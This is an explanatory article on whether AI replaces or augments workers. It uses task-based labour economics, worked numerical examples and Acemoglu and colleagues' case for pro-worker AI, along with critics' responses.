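# Is AI Replacing Workers or Augmenting Them? Firm-Level Evidence on Productivity and Jobs

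## What does it mean for AI to replace a worker or to augment one?

Labour economists ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) replaces workers or augments them. They want to know what happens to a piece of work, and to the person who used to do it, once software can do some or all of it. Economists have asked the same question about looms, tractors and office computers. The question has returned because AI can draft, translate, program and read medical images, which earlier machines did badly or not at all. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argues that the industry focuses too much on using AI to replace workers. Judging that argument requires more precise terms, because people use "replaced by AI" to describe several different events.

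### Tasks, jobs and vacancies

A task is a unit of work, such as pulling a cable through a wall or drafting a clause of a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and writes up findings. O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists 38 tasks for aircraft mechanics and service technicians, from checking the fuselage for invisible cracks to painting it.

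Automation happens when a machine or program takes over a task that a worker used to do. Augmentation happens when a tool helps a worker do a task better or faster, or lets them do new tasks.

Automating a task rarely eliminates a job. A job disappears when technology takes over nearly all of its tasks, or so many that employers stop hiring anyone to do the rest. This happened to telephone switchboard operators, who numbered 350,000 in the US in 1950, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. More often, the job remains but its tasks change. The blog gives the example of its own writer's job, editing an academic journal. The internet changed many of the editor's tasks. For instance, the editor can now look up cited articles without walking to the library stacks, and so checks many more of them.

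AI can also reduce the number of jobs at a firm without anyone being laid off. For example, a small electrical firm with ten electricians might buy software to write quotes and plan routes. When one electrician retires, the owner finds that nine can cover the work and never advertises the post. The firm then has one job fewer than it would have had, and the loss falls on an applicant who never hears about it.

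The effect of automation also depends on whether a machine takes the hard part of a job or the easy part. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project, defines expertise as the specific know-how that a task requires. Workers are paid for expertise only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a guard in a few days. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them the difficult reconciliations. It took over tracking and price calculations from inventory clerks and left them counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson found that accounting clerks became fewer and better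 paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. They add that a task can be hard in one job and easy in another. For example, proofreading is a chore for a professor but specialist work for an editorial assistant.

### Three measures, with one firm's figures

In this invented example, the electrical firm has all ten electricians and sells $1.7 million of work a year. It spends $500,000 of that on cable, fuel and outside services, which leaves $1.2 million of value added. The electricians work 20,000 hours between them and cost the firm $720,000 in pay and benefits.

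Labour productivity is output per hour worked, here $1.2 million divided by 20,000 hours, or $60 an hour. The labour share is the fraction of the value produced that goes to workers, here $720,000, or 60 percent. The other 40 percent covers vans, tools, premises and the owner's profit.

Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital combined. Economists usually work out its growth, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives the standard method in its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*. In simplified form:

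TFP growth = growth in value added − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

Suppose that next year the firm has 10 percent more equipment, the same hours and the same wage bill, and that value added rises by 10 percent after inflation, to $1.32 million. Labour productivity also rises by 10 percent, to $66 an hour. TFP rises by only 6 percent, because the formula attributes 4 points of the growth (40 percent of 10) to the extra equipment. The labour share falls to about 55 percent, although pay has not been cut. If value added had grown by only 4 percent, labour productivity would still have risen, but TFP would not have changed. A company that spends heavily on AI can therefore raise output per worker without becoming more efficient overall.

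For the US as a whole, BLS put the labour share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies into five kinds by how they affect tasks. All five raise labour productivity, but they differ on the other two counts.

| Kind | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
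| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper replaces the old one | Up or down | About the same |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Down | Down |
| New-task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, lighting that senses whether a room is occupied | Up | Up |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on sensor reads blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Unclear |

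An electrician with an electric wire stripper finishes sooner but still does the wiring. Each hour of the electrician's know-how produces more, but the price of wiring may fall faster than the amount people buy rises, so that know-how could become more or less valuable. No task has moved from the worker to the machine, and the labour share stays roughly the same. An improved stripper has much the same effects. The only difference is that the gain comes from improving a machine already in use, and the three economists do not treat the two kinds of technology as fundamentally distinct.

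The cabling robot raises output per hour by replacing electricians' work with a cheaper machine. Skill at cabling then earns little, and the income electricians earned from it goes to the robot's owner. How much expertise this destroys depends on the task. If anyone could learn cabling in an afternoon, the robot destroys little. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated retyping and correction. They resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, because it can produce the stories that studios pay them to write.

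New tasks are work that did not exist before a technology and that people are needed to do. Planning a building's fibre-optic network, for example, became a task only after fibre-optic cable was invented. Such work needs new expertise and moves the division of labour back towards people. Adding more jobs of an existing kind is different. Amazon added 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but they were mostly in warehousing and delivery, which require abilities that most people have or can quickly learn. New work is still common. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work*, 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970.

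Expertise-levelling technology lets a new group of people do an existing task. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen once took a phlebotomist to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician reads the number off a screen. The people newly able to do the task gain, while the skills of those who used to do it become less scarce, unless they can move on to harder cases.

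The definition of augmentation above covers both the better stripper, which improves an existing task, and the fibre-optic network, which creates new ones. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), whose scheme in *Tasks at work* the five kinds extend, warn against calling every technology that works with labour "augmenting". A better drill can lower the pay of people who drill if customers do not want many more holes, whereas in their model new tasks always raise wages.

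### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate these kinds with three AI tools that an airline might buy for its mechanics. The US had about 161,000 such mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and full qualification requires federal exams.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator is a set of cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat, with software that directs the wearer step by step. Its selling point is that "any kid with a screwdriver" could service an airliner. The software takes over the diagnosis. Of the tasks O*NET lists, it detects a burned valve by the sound of the engine, while a person still replaces the worn part. The three economists class the Automator as pure automation because certified mechanics' training would no longer be scarce, and they expect pay to fall. They also acknowledge that it would open the job to people who now earn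 less elsewhere, which makes it look much like expertise-levelling. The difference seems to be whether the newcomer exercises any judgement or only follows instructions.

The AMT Assistant is for trained mechanics, whom the trade calls AMTs. The mechanic uploads test data, photographs and notes, the software suggests further tests and repairs, and the mechanic decides. It also generates realistic faults to practise on. The product fits several categories at once. It creates new tasks, because mechanics can take on rare faults they couldn't handle before. It levels expertise, because juniors can do work that airlines used to keep for veterans, a change the veterans may not welcome. It also automates the paperwork, an important part of the job. Keeping repair logs ranks third in importance among the 38 tasks O*NET lists.

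AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft, first with simulations and later with live support in the field. Demand for that work is growing and almost nobody does it yet, so the tool does not undercut established workers. It is the only one of the three tools that Acemoglu and colleagues call unequivocally "pro-worker", their term for technology that makes human skill and expertise more valuable. They admit that such cases are unusual, and that today's trainees will be established workers by the time a faster version arrives.

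How employers use an AI tool matters as much as how it is designed. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, turns work orders into prompts, shows how to remove a grease stain and checks the finished job by camera. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two technologies are similar, but one company set out to give workers more independence and the other to control them. They also cannot rule out that employers will end up using the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses the Flex app.

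In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Gans distrusts sorting tools this way because nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind a tool will turn out to be. Gans also finds a tension in the definition of "pro-worker," which requires a tool both to widen what workers can do and to keep their expertise valuable, even though expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Schools also make expertise less scarce, and nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers. That objection seriously weakens "pro-worker" as a label for sorting products. It matters much less if the five kinds only describe where tasks go once a tool is in use, which evidence from firms can check.

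### Generative AI and agents

Generative AI, of which ChatGPT is the best-known example, is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or code and produces similar new material on request. Older programs followed rules that programmers wrote, which suited them to routine work. Software that learns from examples can also help with tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as diagnosing a patient or planning a lesson. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment and services company, has built a generative AI assistant for its engineers. It summarises a factory's machine data and drafts the maintenance report, which the engineer then corrects. The time per report has reportedly halved. This is augmentation because the engineer still does the task, only faster.

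An AI agent is a system that performs many-step tasks with little human input. The user sets a goal, and the agent works out the steps, carries them out by operating other software (searching files, running code, sending messages), checks the results and continues until it has finished. It is fairly easy to see who is doing the task when a worker uses a chatbot, because the worker has to do something with each answer, but a worker using an agent may do nothing between the request and the finished product.

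Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating because, they argue, an automatic system must be nearly flawless and a helper need not be. A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnosis without being infallible. But the bar for automation is probably lower than they suggest. People also make mistakes, and a firm can hand a task to an agent that sometimes errs if someone can catch the errors cheaply. As agents improve, they need less checking, so a task can shift gradually from assisted to automated.

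Suppose the electrical firm sets up an agent that reads customers' fault reports, writes the quotes, orders the parts and books the visits. The agent is assisting if the office manager reads every quote before it goes out, but it is doing most of the task if the manager reads only one in twenty. The software, headcount and job title are the same either way, and the owner could truthfully tell a survey in both cases that the firm uses AI to help its staff.

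## How does the choice between automating and augmenting change the demand for labour?

Labour demand is how much work employers want to buy at a given wage. A robot that installs cable and a tool that speeds up the electrician can raise productivity equally but move labour demand in opposite directions. Economists usually analyse these effects with the task model, which Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers published in 2018 and 2019.

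### Three effects

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks that firms assign either to people or to capital, meaning machines and software. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for the same output (the displacement effect). But firms automate a task only when the machine is cheaper than the worker, so costs fall, customers buy more, and employers want more labour for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Labour demand also rises when new tasks for people appear (the reinstatement effect).

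In this model, automation has a displacement effect that lowers labour demand and a productivity effect that raises it. Automation can therefore raise or lower total labour demand, but it always lowers the labour share. New tasks raise labour demand through both a reinstatement effect and a productivity effect.

The simplest version of the model needs one identity:

average wage × number of workers = labour share × output

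The wage bill equals the average wage times the number of workers, and also the labour share times output. If the number of workers stays the same, the average wage changes by roughly the percentage change in the labour share plus the percentage change in output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a model, which they credit to Zeira (1998), where each task takes a fixed fraction of total spending. The labour share is then the fraction of tasks that people do, weighted by each task's share of spending.

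### Three technologies that are equally productive

Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and a labour share of 60 percent, so the wage bill is 60 and the owners of capital receive 40. It can adopt one of three technologies, each of which would raise output by 0.9 percent with the same workers and machines.

The automating technology takes over 3 percent of all tasks, which reduces the share done by people from 60 to 57 percent. The log cost saving on those tasks is 0.3, meaning that the machine does the work for about 74 percent of what the worker cost. Because the tasks account for 3 percent of spending, the saving frees resources worth 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9 percent of output.

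The labour-augmenting technology makes workers 1.5 percent more productive at all the tasks they already do. They do 60 percent of the tasks, so output rises by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 percent, and no tasks move between workers and machines.

The task-creating technology replaces 3 percent of all tasks, previously done by machines, with new work that people do at a cost 0.3 log points lower. Output again rises by 0.9 percent, and people now do 63 percent of tasks.

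| With capital fixed | Output | Labour share | Wage bill | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60.0 | |
| Automation | 100.9 | 57% | 57.5 | −4.1% |
| Labour augmentation | 100.9 | 60% | 60.5 | +0.9% |
| New tasks | 100.9 | 63% | 63.6 | +5.9% |

Under automation, the drop from 60 to 57 lowers the average wage by 5 percent through the displacement effect, and the productivity effect raises it by only 0.9 percent. Under new tasks, the reinstatement effect raises the average wage by 5 percent and the productivity effect adds another 0.9 percent. The change in the average wage is therefore about 10 percentage points higher under new tasks than under automation, although both technologies raise productivity by the same amount.

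The 0.9 percent output gain is an approximation that works for small changes. As tasks shift to machines, wages fall and machines become more expensive to use, which reduces the saving. If 0.3 is the saving at the starting prices, an exact calculation gives an output gain of about 0.7 percent under both automation and new tasks. The wage changes become −4.3 percent under automation and +5.7 percent under new tasks, which changes nothing important.

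### When capital catches up

The table holds the stock of machines fixed, but in practice it would change. Under automation, the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 43.4, so the same machines earn 8.5 percent more. Investors will respond by buying more machines, and each extra machine makes workers more productive in the tasks they still do and pushes the return on capital back down. New tasks have the opposite effect. Capital income falls to 37.3, and owners let some machines wear out without replacing them.

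Suppose this continues until the return on capital is back where it started. Competition keeps prices equal to costs, so any productivity gain has to show up as higher pay for workers or a higher return for capital:

productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the return on capital

The last term is now zero. That leaves 0.9 = 0.6 × wage growth, so the average wage rises by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 percent. This calculation does not depend on which technology produced the 0.9.

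| After capital adjusts | Capital stock | Output | Labour share | Wage bill | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | +15% | 106.8 | 57% | 60.9 | +1.5% |
| Labour augmentation | +1.5% | 101.5 | 60% | 60.9 | +1.5% |
| New tasks | −11% | 96.7 | 63% | 60.9 | +1.5% |

The exact wage figures are 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4 percent. The economy that automated produces much more, but the extra output only pays for the extra machines. The economy with new tasks produces less than it did at the start, but its workers gain just as much because it needs fewer machines. A falling labour share alone therefore doesn't show that workers are worse off.

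The best theoretical argument against worrying about the direction of technology is that labour gains when technology improves. This result has a general proof, and Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, give a short version for an economy with one good and one kind of worker. The wage bill is what remains of output after firms pay for capital and materials. When technology improves, firms use more of both, but each extra unit costs exactly what it adds to output, so the whole gain from the improvement goes to labour.

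Their broader result, which covers any number of goods and kinds of worker, is that average real wages rise as long as investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show them becoming cheaper. They also show that at least one kind of worker must gain even when that condition fails. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) are slightly more cautious and call it "unlikely" that wages fall for all workers. *Automation*, a review of the field by Restrepo (2023), derives the same result from the task model and traces the idea back to 1965.

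The argument rules out some popular claims, such as that automation must impoverish workers as a whole. But it describes only the average outcome in a competitive economy that has fully adjusted. The choice between automating and augmenting could still matter for particular groups of workers, where competition is weak, or while the economy is adjusting.

### Who loses when the average rises

Real economies have many kinds of worker. Suppose clerks earn 20 of the wage bill of 60 and did all the tasks that were automated. Their share of all tasks falls from 20 percent to 17. If they cannot move into other work, they receive 17 percent of the new output of 106.8, or 18.2, so their pay is permanently 9 percent lower. Everyone else's pay rises by about 7 percent, and average pay is still 1.5 percent higher.

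How much this matters depends on how easily people change occupation. If they move freely, pay gaps between occupations stay the same, and all workers gain together. Caselli and Manning think free movement is a reasonable approximation over the long run, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed only modestly. They add that a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers without taxing robots, though they concede that this may be politically difficult.

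They have in mind people who choose an occupation at the start of their careers. A cable installer aged fifty has already chosen, and Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the installer's know-how will be worth little in whatever job comes next, however many jobs there are. A newcomer can learn something else just as easily, so the loss of expertise mainly hurts people already in the trade. It does not show up in the long-run average because they eventually retire. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues observe that, apart from automation, a new technology can displace experienced workers by requiring skills they lack, so new tasks, the most favourable case in the table, can still hurt particular people.

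Some jobs also pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, perhaps because a union bargained for it or because the employer pays extra to keep staff. Suppose a worker costs $36 an hour and could earn $30 in the next best job. A machine that does the work for $33 saves the employer $3 an hour, but the worker loses $6. The economy is $3 an hour poorer because it has spent $33 on a machine to free labour worth $30. Such automation can be profitable and still lower total income, in which case there is no productivity gain to eventually reach workers. Restrepo leaves these premiums out of his main model, as do Caselli and Manning, whose workers are paid exactly what they add. The objection therefore challenges an assumption of the theorem, not just how long its result takes to arrive.

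The adjustment also takes time. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting, without modelling the path between them. In the example, the capital stock must grow by a little over 10 percent before the average wage returns to its starting level, and by about 15 percent for workers to get the full 1.5 percent gain. If that takes a decade, many people will spend a large part of their working lives with wages below the starting level. Technology also keeps changing while capital grows, and steady automation could keep wages continually below their calculated long-run level.

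Capital may also become more expensive. If interest rates rise, or the new machines depend on something scarce, part of the gain goes to lenders or to the owners of the scarce resource. Caselli and Manning's example is a rare earth needed to build robots. For AI it could be electricity or advanced chips. *The Labour Market Impact*, a 2018 set of Bank of England slides, concludes that when wages fall for this reason, the problem is too little investment rather than too much, which is awkward for critics of automation. Firms with growing market power could also take a share of the gain if technology lets them charge a bigger mark-up over their costs.

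The theorem cannot handle the case where robots become identical to people or better, and labour is no longer the scarce input. In Caselli and Manning's equations, wages and prices then both fall to zero, a state of total abundance. They acknowledge that saying anything about how an economy would get there requires a different model.

### So-so automation

With capital fixed, automating 3 percent of tasks cuts the labour share by 5 percent, whatever the machine costs to run. Only the productivity effect depends on how good the machine is. To offset the cut, the machine would have to raise output by about 5 percent. That requires a log cost saving of roughly 1.7 on those tasks, which means doing the work for less than a fifth of what people charged.

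A machine that is barely worth buying, with a log saving of 0.05, does the work for 95 percent of the old cost. Output rises by 0.15 percent, and the average wage falls by 4.9 percent while capital is fixed. After capital adjusts, the average wage rises by only 0.25 percent, and if clerks did all of that work before, their pay ends up about 10 percent lower. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". They displace as many people as brilliant ones do but create very little extra wealth.

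Automation is therefore worst for workers when it saves little. In Restrepo's model, a group's real wage falls only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost saving is small. A large enough saving raises everybody's pay in the model, including that of the people displaced. Someone who expects AI to cut costs enormously therefore has less reason to worry about automation than someone who doubts its productivity.

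### The same sum for one firm

The calculation is different for a single firm because it can expand by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose a firm spends $60 on labour and $40 on everything else for each unit it sells, and AI cuts the labour needed per unit by 10 percent at negligible cost. The unit now costs $94. If the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, its price falls by 6 percent.

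Whether the firm employs more people depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent cut in price. Employment changes by roughly

6 × elasticity − 10 percent

which is zero when the elasticity is 10 / 6, or about 1.7. Below that, the firm sheds labour although its sales grow. In general the elasticity has to exceed one divided by labour's share of cost. The electrical firm from the previous section spends 42 percent of its sales revenue on labour once cable, fuel and outside services count as costs, so its threshold is about 2.4. Cheaper quotes would have to bring in a great deal of extra wiring.

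Labour per unit falls by 10 percent whether software takes over a tenth of the work or makes staff a ninth faster at all of it, so augmentation can also shrink a payroll. How much staff can charge for their skill afterwards is a separate question.

The calculation also assumes that AI is nearly free. If the software costs $4 of the $6 it saves, the price falls by only 2 percent, and the elasticity of demand must exceed about 5 to keep employment from falling. This is so-so automation at the level of a firm. A firm that keeps the saving as profit instead of cutting its price gets no extra sales and needs 10 percent less labour.

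The elasticity of demand one firm faces is usually much higher than its industry's, because a customer who would never buy more wiring will still switch electricians. With an elasticity of 3, the first firm to adopt would add about 8 percent to its workforce. If every firm in the trade then did the same, and customers as a whole responded with an elasticity of 0.5, the trade would employ about 7 percent fewer people. Restrepo warns that comparisons between adopters and other firms mostly measure how strongly business moves between them, and miss the effects that determine overall wages and employment. Most studies of earlier automation find that adopters gained employment relative to competitors, which the model predicts whether or not workers as a whole benefited.

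### What happened in the United States

If automation had been the only kind of technical change, the labour share would have been falling since the Industrial Revolution. Aghion and colleagues note that their simplest model predicts this decline, but that the shares of income going to labour and capital were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the shares held steady because new tasks kept pace with automation.

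Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea by decomposing US labour demand industry by industry. Output growth gives the productivity effect. If an industry's labour share changes by more than movements in wages and the cost of capital can explain, they infer that tasks have shifted between labour and capital. They count a fall in the share as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. They found that employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their 2019 paper because displacement sped up, above all in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity growth slowed. The slower productivity growth makes this look like so-so automation, since productivity growth should have risen if machines had been taking tasks because they were much better at them. *A Task Based Approach to Inequality* (2024) also links the lower labour share and the rising demand for skills to faster automation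 and slower progress in technology that complements people.

The method infers tasks from the labour share without observing them, so an industry in which a few firms gained the power to raise prices would look much the same as one that had bought robots. For more direct evidence, Acemoglu and Restrepo, in work that Restrepo reviews, measured what industries spent on specialised machinery, specialised software and robots between 1987 and 2016. These technologies accounted for half of the fall in the labour share across US industries, and the relationship held after controlling for mark-ups, concentration and the decline of unions. For industrial robots alone, they estimated that an industry going from none to 10 per thousand workers raised its value added by 12.5 percent and cut its employment by 6.25 percent, while its labour share fell by 5 points. By their estimate, all the automation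 since 1980 raised the general level of wages by 6 percent, which is very little for four decades.

Reinstatement is harder to measure because someone has to decide what counts as new work. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Autor and co-authors that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, is that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Data scientist is a recent example. The job title dates from 2008, US statistical agencies first recognised the occupation in 2018, and by 2024 246,000 people worked in it, with median pay of $113,000 a year.

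The estimate is good evidence that new work can appear on the scale needed to offset automation. It is much weaker evidence of how long displaced workers waited for work or whether they got the new jobs, because it counts only where people ended up after 78 years. It also does not show that automation necessarily leads to new work. In the decomposition, displacement sped up while reinstatement slowed down.

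## Why does Acemoglu think AI is being pointed at replacing workers?

In the United States, automation began taking over workers' tasks faster while new tasks for them appeared more slowly. Acemoglu blames this on decisions that companies and governments made, and he thinks the AI industry is now repeating them. His argument has four steps.

1. People choose the direction of technology. The same science can go into machines that take over tasks or into tools that give people new ones, and whoever pays for the work decides on the mix.
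2. The people who now decide lean towards automation. AI developers find it easier to sell, and employers have their own reasons to buy it.
3. This produces small productivity gains and weaker labour demand, because much of the result is so-so automation.
4. A better direction is technically feasible, but the market supplies too little of it.

Someone can accept the first step and reject most of the rest, and Gans comes close to doing so.

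### From *Power and Progress* to the essays of 2026

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, his MIT colleague and fellow 2024 Nobel laureate, made the case for general readers in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). "Technology does not have a preordained direction," they wrote, and they blamed rising inequality largely on how powerful companies chose to use it. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans retells their main example of a good outcome, the spread of electricity. Factories that switched to electric power also hired engineers and managers, who redesigned production and gave blue-collar workers new tasks such as welding and running specialised machines. Higher output then created work for clerks, wholesalers and shops. After the Second World War, unions were strong enough to win workers a share of the gains. In the 1970s and 1980s, politics turned against unions and new tasks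 appeared more slowly.

Acemoglu and Johnson's best evidence that the direction of automation was a choice comes from comparing countries. Where labour had more power, firms automated differently and still competed on world markets. Gans rejects the book's conclusions about AI but finds this a compelling case against inevitability. The comparison is good evidence that more than one direction can be profitable, but weaker evidence about who chooses the direction, because countries with strong unions also differ in how they train workers and in what they produce.

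In the book, Acemoglu and Johnson worried that AI would be mediocre. People have spent centuries getting good at most of what they do, so software that merely replaces them has little room to do better. The book's examples were self-checkout kiosks that work badly and algorithms that replace customer-service staff but do the job worse.

In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues' Hamilton Project paper added an explanation of why the market goes wrong. Two essays followed in July. According to MIT's *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (2026), Acemoglu argued in The Atlantic that four decades of digital technology had raised inequality and polarised the labour market, and that AI will do the same unless someone redirects it. The other essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, appeared in the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI, and Huxiu published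 a Chinese translation, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). In it, Acemoglu argues that making human or machine intelligence imitate the other wastes what each does well, because the two differ in kind. People learn from a few examples, by trial and error and by watching each other, while AI models find patterns in enormous collections of data.

In that essay, Acemoglu uses dictation software as a cautionary example. He injured both arms through repetitive strain in 1997 and became an early user of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already about 95 percent accurate. He expected rapid improvement. But the company that bought Dragon in 2000 went bankrupt within months, the next owner shifted towards medical and business customers, and by his account dictation on a PC is only slightly better today than it was then. He concludes that better underlying technology doesn't turn into useful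 products by itself. The example supports his argument only loosely, because nobody at Dragon neglected its users in order to automate their jobs.

Since 2023, Acemoglu's emphasis has also shifted from the models' weaknesses toward how few people are building the right things with them. He now grants that models have improved much faster than he and many others expected, though he still estimates that AI will fully take over about 5 percent of work within ten years.

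### What employers gain from automating

Acemoglu and colleagues admit that firms should want to buy pro-worker tools without outside encouragement. A tool that makes staff more capable lets a firm produce more with the same people, and a profit-seeking firm should buy whatever raises productivity most. They therefore need to explain why firms would not buy these tools.

Their most developed reason is the pay premium that some jobs carry, which economists call a rent. If only a firm's own specialists know how to make its hit product, they can bargain for a share of the profit, and managers can take that share back by making the specialists easier to replace.

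This can bias firms toward technology that replaces workers. In the earlier example, replacing a $36-an-hour worker with a $33 machine gained the employer $3 an hour and cost the economy $3. Suppose the employer could instead buy a tool that lets the same worker produce an extra $5 an hour after covering its own cost. The tool makes the worker harder to replace, so the worker bargains for half the gain and the firm keeps $2.50. The firm buys the machine because it gains $3 that way, and the economy loses $3 an hour when it could have gained $5.

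In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, first released in 2024, Acemoglu and Restrepo used US data from 1980 to 2016 to test whether employers aim automation at jobs that carry a pay premium. They sorted workers into about 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace, and compared groups that lost many tasks to automation with groups that lost few. If automation only took tasks away, everyone in a group should lose about the same percentage of pay, because they all compete for the remaining work. If employers target jobs with a premium, the best-paid members should lose the most. In the groups more exposed to automation, pay fell most towards the top.

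They estimate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and that lost premiums make up about a fifth of automation's share. They also estimate that the loss of premiums cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation, leaving $1 to $4 of every $10 it could have added to output.

The finding may have another explanation: the best-paid people in a group may have skills that official statistics don't record, and machines may have replaced those skills. Their pay would fall in the same pattern, but the machines would have saved real resources, so there would be no large inefficiency. The data also stop in 2016, so they cover robots and older software. The idea that employers aim generative AI at wage premiums in the same way is still a conjecture.

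Surveillance can shrink wage premiums without automating any tasks. Employers often pay generously because they cannot watch everyone and want people to care about the work. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that cheap AI monitoring weakens this motive. They cite Teleperformance, a call-centre contractor in Colombia, where software analyses video from employees' homes, logs people as idle when they stop typing and sends managers screenshots of people eating at their desks.

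Where relations with a union are bad, managers may also automate to depend less on its members, to strengthen their position in the next negotiation, or eventually to get rid of the union. This motive is plausible in car plants and ports, but it cannot explain much of the direction of AI in the US, where only about 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to a union.

### What developers gain from selling automation

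Developers build what customers will pay for, so when employers prefer automation, developers build it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that developers also have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI firms already know how to build automation software and sell it to large companies, so more of it is the easy next product. Pro-worker tools may need years of investment, while automation products are ready for sale. On a panel reported by MIT Sloan, Acemoglu and the other speakers blamed vendors who profit from automation, scale and capturing data. He also complained to MIT Technology Review, in a remark reproduced by MIT, that companies market AI agents as replacements for people, which he called "a losing proposition".

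In this account, market concentration favours automation because dominant firms may fear that pro-worker products would eat into their main business, and because start-ups often build on those firms' platforms and hope to sell to them, which gives them little reason to back a rival idea. Concentration alone would not have this effect, since a monopolist would sell whichever tool earned the most. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Acemoglu went further and placed the largest AI companies among what he calls extractive institutions, citing their concentrated ownership, their influence over regulators and a business that collects data and attention at scale.

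Acemoglu also blames the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so by definition AGI would be able to replace people at most jobs. In explaining why he signed a public statement on AI, Acemoglu called the current focus on AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Smith quotes this in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, then argues that steering AI is a bad policy idea. The goal may also affect employers, since a manager who expects AGI within a few years has little reason to spend money now on tools that make staff more skilled.

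Acemoglu has not settled whether pro-worker AI can be built on the labs' current models. If the labs' goal determines the direction of AI, models built in pursuit of AGI should be a poor basis for tools that help workers. But he and his co-authors describe pro-worker AI as a different vision for using existing and emerging technology, and in his July essay he calls it easy to develop with current models. On the MIT Sloan panel, by contrast, he argued that pro-worker tools need different architectures from general-purpose models, along with specialised data from experts. The working examples support the view in the July essay. Schneider Electric's maintenance assistant and the cleaners' assistant both run on large language models, the general-purpose kind that the labs sell to everyone. If current models are enough, the choice between automating and augmenting lies mostly with employers and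 the firms that build applications, and the labs' ambitions matter less than Acemoglu suggests.

Huxiu's summary of the July essay lists four causes of the obsession with automation: established business models, concentrated markets, the fixation on superhuman machines, and technology leaders who underrate human skill. All four concern the industry, whereas the pay premiums, which have the best evidence behind them, motivate its customers.

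### How much evidence there is of a tilt

The argument's weak point is that nobody has measured how far AI development leans toward replacing workers. Acemoglu and colleagues write that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on anecdotal evidence that much of the industry's effort goes into automating tasks and pursuing AGI. They call their view that firms are passing up profitable pro-worker tools an "informal assessment". In the abstract of the Brookings edition, market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. The wording in their National Bureau of Economic Research abstract, "may lead to underinvestment", is closer to what they have shown.

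Anecdotes are a poor guide to how much AI use is automation because they come largely from marketing and AI executives' public statements. A company can buy an agent that the vendor advertises as a digital employee and use it to draft letters that staff then rewrite. Only records of what people do with AI at work can settle the question.

There is firmer evidence that a better direction is feasible. One example the three economists give is food delivery in China, where riders have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. Riders with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than other riders with similar experience. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform added a chatbot to the app that turns the rider's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired riders then outperformed the rest, since they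 tended to work longer hours and stay in the job longer.

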